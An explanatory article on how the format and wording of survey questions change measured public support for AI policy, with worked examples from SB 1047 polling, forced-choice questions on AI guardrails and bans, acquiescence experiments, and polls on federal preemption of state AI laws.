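# How Survey Question Format Changes Measured Public Priorities on AI Policy

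## What do surveys about AI policy measure, and in which formats?

In a mid-May Fox News (2026) poll, 78% of registered US voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). In a survey of 3,008 people for the magazine The Argument about two weeks later, 6% of registered voters listed AI among their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

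Legislators, companies and campaign groups quote figures like these as evidence of what the public wants from AI policy, and the figures often seem to conflict. Some of the conflict is real, because opinion changes and many people have not thought much about the subject, but much of it comes from the kind of answer the pollster allows. For example, a voter who tells one interviewer that regulating AI is very urgent does not contradict herself by telling another that the top two issues are the cost of living and health care.

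### Direction, priority and intensity

The phrase "public support for AI regulation" can cover three things. Direction is whether a person favours or opposes a policy. Priority is how high the person ranks it against other policies that compete for attention or money. Intensity is how much the person cares about getting the outcome they prefer, which shows in what they would do for it, such as giving up an evening, donating money, or refusing to vote for a candidate they otherwise like.

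*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) assigns each person *i* a number *u<sub>ik</sub>* between −1 and 1 for each proposed reform *k*. People with numbers closer to 1 are more likely to take action for the reform that requires personal sacrifice, while those with numbers closer to −1 are more likely to act against it. The sign shows the direction of a person's preference, and the absolute value shows its intensity. The notation has no separate symbol for priority, but comparing the absolute values of one person's numbers across issues shows that person's priorities.

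A voter can rank an issue first without feeling strongly about it. Suppose the intensity of a voter's opinion is 0.2 on mandatory safety testing for AI and 0.1 on everything else. Testing is this voter's top priority, but the voter will do almost nothing about it. A neighbour with an intensity of 0.7 on testing and 0.9 on abortion ranks testing second, but may well write to a senator about both.

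Policymakers usually need to know the public's priorities, because committee time, money and staff are scarce. Finding one more majority in favour of regulating AI adds little, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) already found strong support in all seven countries it surveyed, including Brazil and China. Direction, meaning whether people support or oppose a policy, is enough when a single bill is up for a vote and nothing competes with it. Intensity, meaning how strongly people feel, helps predict who will remember the vote. A policy that 70% mildly support and 15% furiously oppose can be risky for a politician to back. Direction is the easiest of the three to measure with one short question, which may be why so many polls measure only direction.

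### Nine formats

The running examples are three policies: safety testing of AI systems before release, rules that protect children from harmful chatbots, and protection for workers whose jobs AI could replace.

In a rating question, respondents rate one item at a time on a scale. An example would be "How urgent is it for the government to require safety testing of AI?" The Fox News urgency question was also a rating question, with four answers from extremely urgent to not at all urgent. Respondents can give the top rating to as many items as they like.

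A support-or-oppose question describes one policy and asks whether the respondent is for or against it. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), pollsters told 750 Republican voters that President Trump was considering a plan to let the federal government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their public release. They then asked whether the voters supported or opposed the plan, and 47% supported it strongly and 30% somewhat. This format measures which side respondents take, and the word "strongly" gives some indication of how intensely they hold that view.

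A forced-choice question requires respondents to pick one of two or more stated alternatives. Fox News asked respondents to choose between two aims for AI regulation, protecting the public even if innovation slows and promoting innovation even if risks grow, and interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one. The question paired each aim with a downside, which support-or-oppose questions usually leave out.

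A pick-one list extends the forced choice to a longer set of options, as in "Which one of these AI policies should Congress pass first?" In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, then the second biggest from the remaining 15. First-choice shares must add up to 100%, so one item can gain only if another loses. The results also depend heavily on which items the pollster lists. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that after the 2008 presidential election, 58% of people who heard a list of five issues chose the economy as the one that had mattered most to their vote. Only 35% of those who answered in their own words named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list.

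A ranking question asks respondents to order several items, as in "Put these three AI policies in order, from the one Congress should handle first to the one it should handle last." It records the second and third choices, which a pick-one question doesn't, but not how much more a respondent cares about one item than the next. Someone who considers the top two almost tied can give the same ranking as someone who cares only about the first. Long lists are also tedious to rank, since ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

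Best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff, makes long lists manageable by showing respondents a few items at a time. A respondent sees, say, four AI policies out of twelve, marks the most important and the least important, and then does the same with another set. Each set takes a few seconds, and the two marks show which policy the respondent considers more important in five of the six possible pairs. In the simplest analysis, a policy's score is the number of times people marked it most important minus the number of times they marked it least important.

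Budget allocation questions ask respondents for amounts instead of an order, as in "You have $100 million to spend on AI policy. How would you divide it between safety testing, child protection and job protection?" An answer of $48 million, $45 million and $7 million shows a near-tie between safety testing and child protection that a ranking would hide.

In quadratic voting, respondents get a fixed budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on one item uses *v*² credits. Cavaillé and colleagues gave respondents 100 credits to spend for or against ten policy proposals. One vote on a proposal used 1 credit, two used 4, and ten would have used all 100. For AI policy, the instruction might be "Use your credits to vote for or against each of these ten AI proposals." Going from one vote to two takes 3 more credits, while going from nine to ten takes 19, so respondents who say they support a cause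 but care little about it have a reason to spend fewer credits on it. The task also takes more thought than a rating scale, and Cavaillé and colleagues warn that some people may fall back on shortcuts.

In a conjoint experiment, people judge packages of features that researchers vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg showed pairs of proposals for AI rules to 14,239 people and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. Each proposal combined an objective (innovation or safety), a regulator (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international), giving eight possible combinations. Respondents also rated each proposal separately. The random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices without asking about it directly.

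### Format, wording and the split-sample experiment

A survey question's format is the kind of answer the pollster allows, and its wording is the text of the question. In the ARI question, the scale from support to oppose is part of the format, and the mention of President Trump is part of the wording.

Two polls from May 2026 show how much question format can matter even when both questions use the word "urgent." Fox News had voters rate how urgent AI regulation was, while Quinnipiac University (2026) asked voters to pick the most urgent issue facing the country from a list of ten. In the Quinnipiac poll, the economy got 31%, preserving democracy got 26%, and no other issue reached 10%, whereas all ten could have scored 78% if voters had rated each one separately.

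Researchers measure the effect of a format or phrase with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. The groups differ only by chance, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the version. Pew Research Center did this in January 2002 with two wordings of a forced-choice question. Interviewers asked half of a sample whether President Bush should concentrate more on domestic policy or on foreign policy, and domestic policy led by 52% to 34%. For other respondents, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and domestic policy trailed by 33% to 52%.

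Pew Research Center (2019) compared two question formats among 4,581 US adults. Half saw a list of bad experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and ticked every one that had happened to them or their immediate family. The other half answered yes or no to each experience in turn. Pew concluded that the yes-or-no format tends to be more accurate, especially on sensitive subjects, and it now generally avoids tick-all lists. However, these questions asked about events that either happened or did not, while there is no outside record of how much a voter cares about AI policy.

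The Fox News and Argument polls differ in sample, date and subject as well as format, so they are not an experiment of this kind. One question was about government regulation and the other was about AI as an issue. Format is the most likely explanation for most of the 72-point gap, but two separate polls cannot prove it.

### Three ordinary errors

Sampling error arises because pollsters interview some people and not others. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

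1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For the 6% figure, which comes from 3,008 respondents, it is less than 1 point, far too small to explain the difference from 78%. Real margins are often wider than the formula gives. Echelon Insights reported ±3.7 points for 1,012 voters, where the formula gives 3.1, presumably to allow for weighting. Margins are also wider for subgroups, at about 6 points for 250 respondents.

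Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Lundgren and Tallberg measured general support by asking how far people agreed or disagreed that AI requires regulation. A respondent who agrees with most statements would count as a supporter of regulation, but would count as an opponent if the statement were that AI needs no rules. Pew Research Center notes that acquiescence is more common among less educated and less informed respondents and stronger when an interviewer is present, and it recommends asking people to choose between two statements instead. On AI regulation, at least, acquiescence does not seem to create the majority in favor. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 international survey in which 71% of people disagreed with the reverse statement, that regulation was not needed.

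A random response is an answer that does not depend on the respondent's views, such as leaving a ranking in the order shown. How much random responses distort the results depends on the format. If a fifth of respondents click blindly, they add about 10 points to each side of a two-way choice. On a list of 16 issues, they add 1.25 points to each, which is about a fifth of a 6% result. Pollsters shuffle the order of lists so that no item benefits from its position. Shuffling spreads the random responses evenly across the items but does not remove them, so the results still understate support for popular items and overstate it for obscure ones.

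### One public, several results

Different formats can produce different results even without any of these errors. Imagine a public made up of three groups, in which everyone is attentive and honest and has settled views. Each person places a value from 0 to 10 on each of the three policies.

| Group | Share of public | Child protection | Safety testing | Job protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 9 | 2 |
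| B | 35% | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 25% | 6 | 10 | 5 |

The average rating for safety testing is 0.40 × 9 + 0.35 × 9 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.25, far above the averages for child protection (6.55) and job protection (5.55), calculated the same way.

Testing wins both forced choices between two policies. It beats child protection 60% to 40%, because groups B and C prefer it and only group A doesn't. It beats job protection 65% to 35%, because groups A and C prefer it and only group B doesn't.

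If each person names a single priority, group A (40%) names child protection, group B (35%) names jobs, and group C (25%) names testing. Testing comes last, even though it beat each of the other policies head to head.

In a budget question, whether testing gets the largest share depends on how people divide the money. If they divide it in proportion to how much they value each option, testing gets 9/21 of the money from each person in group A, 9/22 in group B and 10/21 in group C. Weighted by group size, that is about 43% of all the money, the largest share. If each person gives everything to their favourite option, testing gets 25%. Both ways of answering are sensible, because someone who thinks the last dollar spent on child protection does as much good as the first should spend it all there, while someone who expects diminishing returns should spread the money.

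| Format | Safety testing | Child protection | Job protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 9.25 | 6.55 | 5.55 |
| Support, if people back whatever they value at 5 or more | 100% | 65% | 60% |
| Named as the one priority | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.75 | 1.95 | 2.30 |
| Best-worst score (% most important minus % least important) | +25 | +5 | −30 |
| Budget in proportion to value | 43% | 31% | 26% |
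| Budget all on the favourite | 25% | 40% | 35% |

Respondents hold the same views in every row. Testing does well in formats that count second choices because it is everyone's first or second choice. A pick-one list counts only first choices, so testing gets no credit from groups A and B, which rate it one point below their favourite. The pick-one result is also sensitive to small changes in ratings. If group A swapped its 10 and its 9, the average rating of testing would rise only from 9.25 to 9.65, but its share as top priority would rise from 25% to 65%.

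The numbers in this example were chosen to make the formats disagree. If most people put the same policy first, the formats would largely agree. The averages also rest on the assumption that a 9 from someone in group A means as much as a 9 from someone in group B, which real surveys cannot easily check.

### The surveys that exist

The best overview of surveys on AI is the 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It draws on AI SHARE, a database of English-language survey questions built by researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere. The database holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies that appeared between 2014 and 2023. Of those studies, 189 surveyed the general public, and academics produced 92% of the 189, so the database probably underrepresents the commercial and advocacy polls that make headlines. The field is young,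 with over half of the surveys dating from 2022 and 2023.

Survey quality varies a lot. Of the 112 studies that the reviewers could classify by sampling method, 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population. Another 39% made some attempt to match the population. Only 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The standard margin of error strictly applies only to these samples. In addition, 11% of the surveys offered a "don't know" option. Without one, a person who has never thought about AI licensing may well give a non-attitude, an answer with no prior view behind it, and the pollster will count it like any other answer.

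About 75% of the questions went only to people in the Global North and less than 10% only to people in the Global South. The United States alone accounts for 31%. About 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe, 7% about behaviour and 4% about feelings, so they provide little evidence of how strongly people feel. As of January 2025, the reviewers knew of no survey that had tracked US attitudes to AI over the years using the same questions.

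Dreksler and colleagues observe that surveys on AI governance seldom present people with trade-offs between policies, and that too little research weighs AI policy against other political issues. This is the largest gap for anyone trying to learn about priorities. Some newer work does present trade-offs between policies. Fox News named a drawback of each option when it asked people to choose between safeguards and innovation, and Lundgren and Tallberg built their whole experiment around competing options.

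## How much can the wording of a support-or-oppose question change the result?

An AI safety bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), had the support of 77% of likely California voters in a May 2024 poll and 28% in an August poll. The pollsters described the bill in very different terms, and most respondents probably knew little else about it. There is little sign that Californians changed their minds over the summer.

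Few AI bills have been polled so often in so short a time. Supporters and opponents both commissioned polls, and in September a supporter and a critic wrote a question together.

### Three months of polling on SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

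The American Prospect reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, commissioned the May poll. A California State Senate press release lists that group among the bill's three sponsors. For that poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), interviewers questioned 800 likely voters between May 18 and 22. They described a proposal under which companies would test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons. Respondents heard no objections to the proposal. Support was 77%, and it rose to 82% after they heard more about the bill's provisions.

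In July the AI Policy Institute, a research group that favors regulation, presented both sides' arguments in a poll of 1,000 Californians. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported 59% support and 20% opposition. Respondents read that powerful AI might aid cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also read opponents' claims that the bill's supporters were fearmongering and that it would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers.

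The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of August 4 and 5 found that 65% of 1,000 voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support had risen since July, but opposition had risen almost as much, because the undecided share had fallen from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July and 72% in August.

Days later, in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, the firm Bold Decision asked 1,005 likely voters about the bill from August 9 to 12. It found that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

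### The Chamber's question, sentence by sentence

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the Chamber's questions in full. Just before the SB 1047 question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The pollster then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important. Most respondents had therefore just endorsed California's leadership in AI when they were asked about a bill that would supposedly endanger it.

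The Chamber's question opened by saying that SB 1047 would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed." This had some basis, since the bill included a new oversight body, the Frontier Model Division, inside an existing agency. But respondents did not learn that the rules covered only very expensive models, or why anyone wanted the rules. The Chamber had also led with the least popular of the eight provisions tested in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which reproduces the July questionnaire. In that survey, 53% supported creating the division and 13% opposed it, while 74% supported requiring safety measures.

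The question then included a warning that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they failed to implement "orders from state bureaucrats." The size of the fines is defensible. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, which would be $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million model. But a company that spends $100 million on training one model is not a small startup in any ordinary sense. The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" is also hard to defend. The American Prospect reported that the attorney general could sue over actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety if the developer had ignored its own safety plan or the plan fell short of industry practice.

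In the third sentence, the Chamber told respondents that "some say" burdensome regulations like SB 1047 would push companies out of California, taking jobs and investment with them. This is a real argument, and the July poll had included it too, but the Chamber offered no reply to it. A supporter might have pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it just by moving its headquarters.

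The question ended by asking for respondents' opinion "given everything you just read." They had read nothing about safety tests, catastrophic harm or biological weapons, and the word "safety" did not appear in the question.

The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener replied that it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring," which was closer to the truth, at least about the startups. Still, the result suggests how voters might react to an unanswered opposition campaign. The 77% figure has the same kind of limitation in the other direction, though its question described the bill more accurately. Rosenblatt's memo goes further than either result, stating that voters "express great concern" about the bill's effects on innovation and jobs. None of the memo's five questions asked whether voters were concerned about those effects,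 and the concern came from the wording of the SB 1047 question.

### A question that both sides wrote

In September the institute's director, Daniel Colson, agreed on the wording of a new poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the text that 1,018 likely California voters read on September 13 and 14. The text listed the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and provision for lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and supporters' concerns about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of the voters polled, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

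At about the same time, YouGov surveyed registered voters nationwide using nearly the same text as the May poll. The client was Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill. In the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78% supported the bill and 12% opposed it.

| Dates in 2024 | Commissioned or run by | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
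|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not published | – |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| August 4–5 | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 US registered voters | 78% | 12% | 87% |
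| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 71% |

The joint poll establishes the direction of opinion about as well as a single poll can, because supporters outnumbered opponents by 37 points even though a critic of the bill had helped choose the objections. Anyone who cites the Chamber's poll as proof that Californians opposed SB 1047 would need to explain why opposition was lower when voters read a description that a critic had accepted.

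The 34-point difference in support does not isolate the effect of the Chamber's wording, because it also reflects a month of news coverage, different online samples and different answer options, since the Chamber offered "neutral" as a choice. The 62% figure is not the true level of support either, because the question's wording depended on who negotiated it. Ball's main objection concerned open-source AI, while a business lobbyist would probably have insisted on mentioning jobs. The other polls suggest that wording mattered much more than date or sample. Nearly identical text got 77% support in California in May and 78% nationwide in September, although the effects of changing the date and the sample could have canceled out.

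Results also varied within the joint poll, among the same voters on the same two days. After reading a longer set of arguments, voters sided with supporters by 54% to 28%. When the pollsters named prominent people and organizations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%.

Answer options can also create a gap between polls. The YouGov survey asked whether California Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no "not sure" option, and 80% said sign. In the institute's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign, which reduces the difference between the polls from 28 points to one.

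Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Neither the Chamber's question nor the joint question had included that objection. He could not infer from a large majority for safety testing whether $100 million was the right threshold.

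Exactly a year later, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (Wilson Sonsini, 2025) describes as a pared-back successor. Large developers must publish how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks, and most provisions took effect on January 1, 2026. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates a way to report serious safety incidents to the state, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

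### Leading questions

Measuring the effect of wording properly requires a split-sample experiment. The polling company YouGov ran one in Britain on whether the UK should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a subject many people have no firm view on.

| Version | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, to control the borders better | 38% | 41% | 21% |
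| Agree or disagree: remain, to protect everyone's rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Withdraw or stay? (no reasons given) | 20% | 48% | 32% |

The reason for staying seems to have persuaded mostly undecided people. Compared with the neutral version, the share for staying was 13 points higher, while the share for leaving barely differed. The reason for leaving probably also persuaded some people who would otherwise have chosen to stay. This kind of wording can easily shift poll results on AI bills because so many people are undecided about them. In July 2024, 38% of Californians were not sure how their state legislators should vote on SB 1047.

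Both slanted versions also used an agree-or-disagree format, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a one-sided reason from that of acquiescence. YouGov tried to isolate acquiescence in a second experiment, about whether the British government was doing enough to help Ukraine. When asked "do you agree" that it was not doing enough, 22% of respondents agreed, and the wording "agree or disagree" made no real difference (24%). When the choices were too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% said too little.

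YouGov attributes the drop of five to seven points to acquiescence, but some of it may have occurred because only the last version offered a comfortable middle answer. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes experiments in which offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 points.

Their review also helps explain why adding "or disagree" made so little difference. Researchers had generally found that token alternatives like this had small effects, but that stating the actual alternative often had large ones. To be balanced, a question therefore needs to tell respondents what an opponent would say, as well as include the word "oppose."

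### Reversed statements

Reversing the statement is a cleaner test of acquiescence. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman report, 59.6% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. Another group saw the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame, and only 43.2% disagreed. If the question's form had no effect, the two figures should match.

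Suppose a share *t* of respondents really blames individuals, and acquiescence raises the measured share by *d* points when they express that view by agreeing with the statement and lowers it by *d* points when they express it by disagreeing. Then *t* + *d* = 59.6 and *t* − *d* = 43.2, so *t* is 51.4% and *d* is 8.2 points. This calculation assumes for convenience that the two distortions are equal, which nobody has shown to be true in general.

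Political scientists later did the same with 53 questions in the United States and China, mainly about political rumors and facts. In all but one case, more people endorsed a claim by agreeing with it than by disagreeing with its opposite. For example, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed with the statement that they need not accept one.

The researchers also concluded that less educated people acquiesced more, as decades of earlier work had suggested, but this result came from a coding error. In one survey, 14 of the 2,055 respondents had chosen "none of the above" for their education, which the survey platform recorded as −3105. The analysis treated education as a number, so these 14 responses greatly distorted the estimate. Without them, the relationship reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most.

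The team that found the error suspected the new result was also wrong, and repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. On Lucid/Cint, the platform used for the original survey, the gap between a statement and its reverse averaged about 12 points and again grew with education. On a higher-quality panel, the gap was about 5 points and was unrelated to education. The most likely explanation is that some respondents on the first panel claimed degrees they did not have and clicked "agree" without much thought. Attention checks reduced the problem but did not remove it.

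### The agree-or-disagree questions on controlling AI

The same supplier, Cint Exchange, provided the panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a prominent AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely US voters conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Three of the poll's questions asked whether respondents agreed with a statement.

| Statement, in short | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
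|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Loss of control is a serious risk, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |

If the 12-point gap on Lucid/Cint applied here, about 70% to 74% would reject the reversed statements, and the midpoints would be 76% to 80%. This estimate is rough because the gap comes from questions about political events, not policies. But acquiescence would have to be several times stronger to produce these majorities by itself. Most people in the 2022 international survey also rejected the statement that AI needs no regulation, which is independent evidence against acquiescence being the whole explanation.

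The missing counterarguments may matter more. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of eight support-or-oppose questions from the same poll, each with arguments for and against. Support ranged from 55% for working with other countries on shared safety standards to 71% for a bill requiring safety tests before release. Even the most popular proposal was 11 points below the least popular control statement. The policies differ, so this gap does not measure the effect of wording. But the control statements mentioned no drawbacks, and almost anyone can support an off switch if they assume it has none and always works. The institute acknowledges that the question did not specify a mechanism.

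The statement about Congress also combines a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control with a proposal for what Congress should do about it. A respondent who doubts the risk but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Questions about banning AI have another wording problem. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Rugg asked half of his sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and 75% said no. He asked the other half whether it should forbid them, and 54% said yes. The two answers mean the same thing in practice, but their shares differed by 21 points. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

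The gap between "not allow" and "forbid" answers varies by question. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, 32% would not allow marriages between Black and white people, while 19% would forbid them. In the same survey, 35% would not allow an admitted communist to speak, and 34% would forbid it. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), a meta-analysis of research since 1940, found a large average effect with huge variation and emphasized the strength of people's attitudes as part of the explanation.

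*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) argues that people asked whether to "forbid" something and people asked whether to "allow" it hold similar attitudes but translate them into answers differently. Someone with a moderate view may find "yes, forbid" too harsh and "yes, allow" too much like approval, and so say no to either question. Ten experiments suggested that this explanation is incomplete, because answers to "allow" questions also have less clear meanings.

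For AI, this means that a poll asking whether the government should allow companies to build superhuman AI will probably find more opposition to building it than a poll asking whether the government should forbid it. The size of the difference is hard to predict, but it should be larger if people's views on the subject are weak. In the June 2026 poll, new data centers "would not be allowed" under one option, while building more powerful AI "would be made illegal for the time being" under another. Some of any difference in support between the two bans may therefore come from the verb.

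## What changes when people must choose between policies?

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters two questions that included an identically worded option to ban new data centers in their community. The share choosing the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails such as safety requirements and transparency rules.

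A support-or-oppose question leaves respondents to imagine what will happen if the policy isn't adopted. A forced choice gives them a rival policy or a drawback to consider. It also leaves less room for acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked. But a respondent who wants both options has to drop one, a respondent who wants neither has to endorse something, and a respondent with no view may pick at random. Unless the pollster also offers answers such as "both," "neither" or "don't know," all of them count as supporters of whatever they picked.

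### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The institute asked people to choose between three approaches to advanced AI, two at a time. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build in safety measures against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no additional rules. Three similar questions covered data centers.

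| Options | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| AI: guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| AI: a ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Data centers: guardrails or no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Data centers: guardrails or a ban | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Data centers: a ban or no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

Both sets of pairs imply the same order, with guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. Pairwise results do not always imply an order, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every individual's preferences are consistent.

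The pairs also allow a rough estimate of how many people want a ban most. Suppose everyone sees guardrails as the middle option, so that anyone whose favorite is a ban would take guardrails over no regulation. Then the 21% who chose an AI ban over guardrails are the people whose favorite is a ban. The ban got 63% against no regulation, so the other 42 points came from people who prefer guardrails to a ban. For data centers, the same arithmetic gives 38 points from people whose favorite is a ban and 19 from people who prefer guardrails.

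About two-thirds of the support for the AI ban was a second choice, compared with one-third for the data-center ban. This estimate ignores changes in the "not sure" share. It also assumes that similar people answered each question, which should be roughly true whether the institute asked everyone every question or split the sample.

In its report on the poll, the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated option than as a call for prohibition, which fits these numbers. It likewise concludes from the data-center results that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules. That is less convincing, because most supporters of the data-center ban still chose it when guardrails were an option. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also suggests that the opposition is broader. In its survey of 1,320 adults that June and July,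 61% opposed new data centers in their area and 14% supported them, even though respondents could choose "neither", as 25% did.

The published wording of the three AI pairs contains no counterargument to regulation, although the institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached." The description of guardrails mentions bioweapons and human control but not delays, costs or red tape, and the description of "no regulation" gives no reason to want it. The 78% figure therefore shows how often respondents chose guardrails over a weakly presented alternative.

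Other questions in the poll set guardrails against stronger alternatives. Support for government oversight fell to 69% when the alternative was to focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly, and to 68% against "light-touch oversight", in which the government steps in mainly after problems occur. Respondents preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The alternative's share rose from 8% to 24% as it became more like something a legislator might propose. Support was 71%, 65% and 59% on three support-or-oppose questions that included arguments from both sides. These results overlap with the forced-choice results, so support, which ranged from 59% to 78%, seems to depend more on what the question describes than on whether it is a forced choice.

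All eight results favored oversight by at least five to two. The AI Policy Institute's sympathies probably affected which alternatives it tested, but are unlikely to explain margins this large. The institute is open about these sympathies; in its *New Polling*, about a January 2026 survey, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network cites "our polling" as a reason "we need AI legislation now."

Offering more than two approaches does not seem to reduce support for mandatory standards either. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes an earlier question with four approaches, from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. 80% chose mandatory standards, with a government board certifying new models before release.

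### Should Washington or the states regulate AI?

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1, but in November House Majority Leader Steve Scalise expressed interest in adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Two polls from that month seem to contradict each other on whether voters wanted preemption.

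The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* (2025) reports that 57% of voters opposed preemption, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,978 registered voters, found that 71% preferred a single national AI policy and 29% preferred 50 separate state policies.

The first poll asked voters whether they supported or opposed using a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. It didn't tell them whether Congress would replace the state rules with its own. Mentioning the military spending bill probably made little difference, though using one may sound underhanded. In a June question about simply blocking states for ten years, which the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* quotes in full, 55% were opposed, 18% were in favor and 27%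 were unsure.

TechNet asked respondents which arrangement would be ideal, "a single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and had them choose even if neither was exactly right. It did not tell them that a national policy might cancel state laws, or what the policy would contain. Someone who wants strict federal licensing and someone who wants Washington to leave AI companies alone could both choose the national option. A respondent might also want a national minimum that states could add to. Later in the survey, 70% agreed that national standards are crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", which suggests that this idea is popular.

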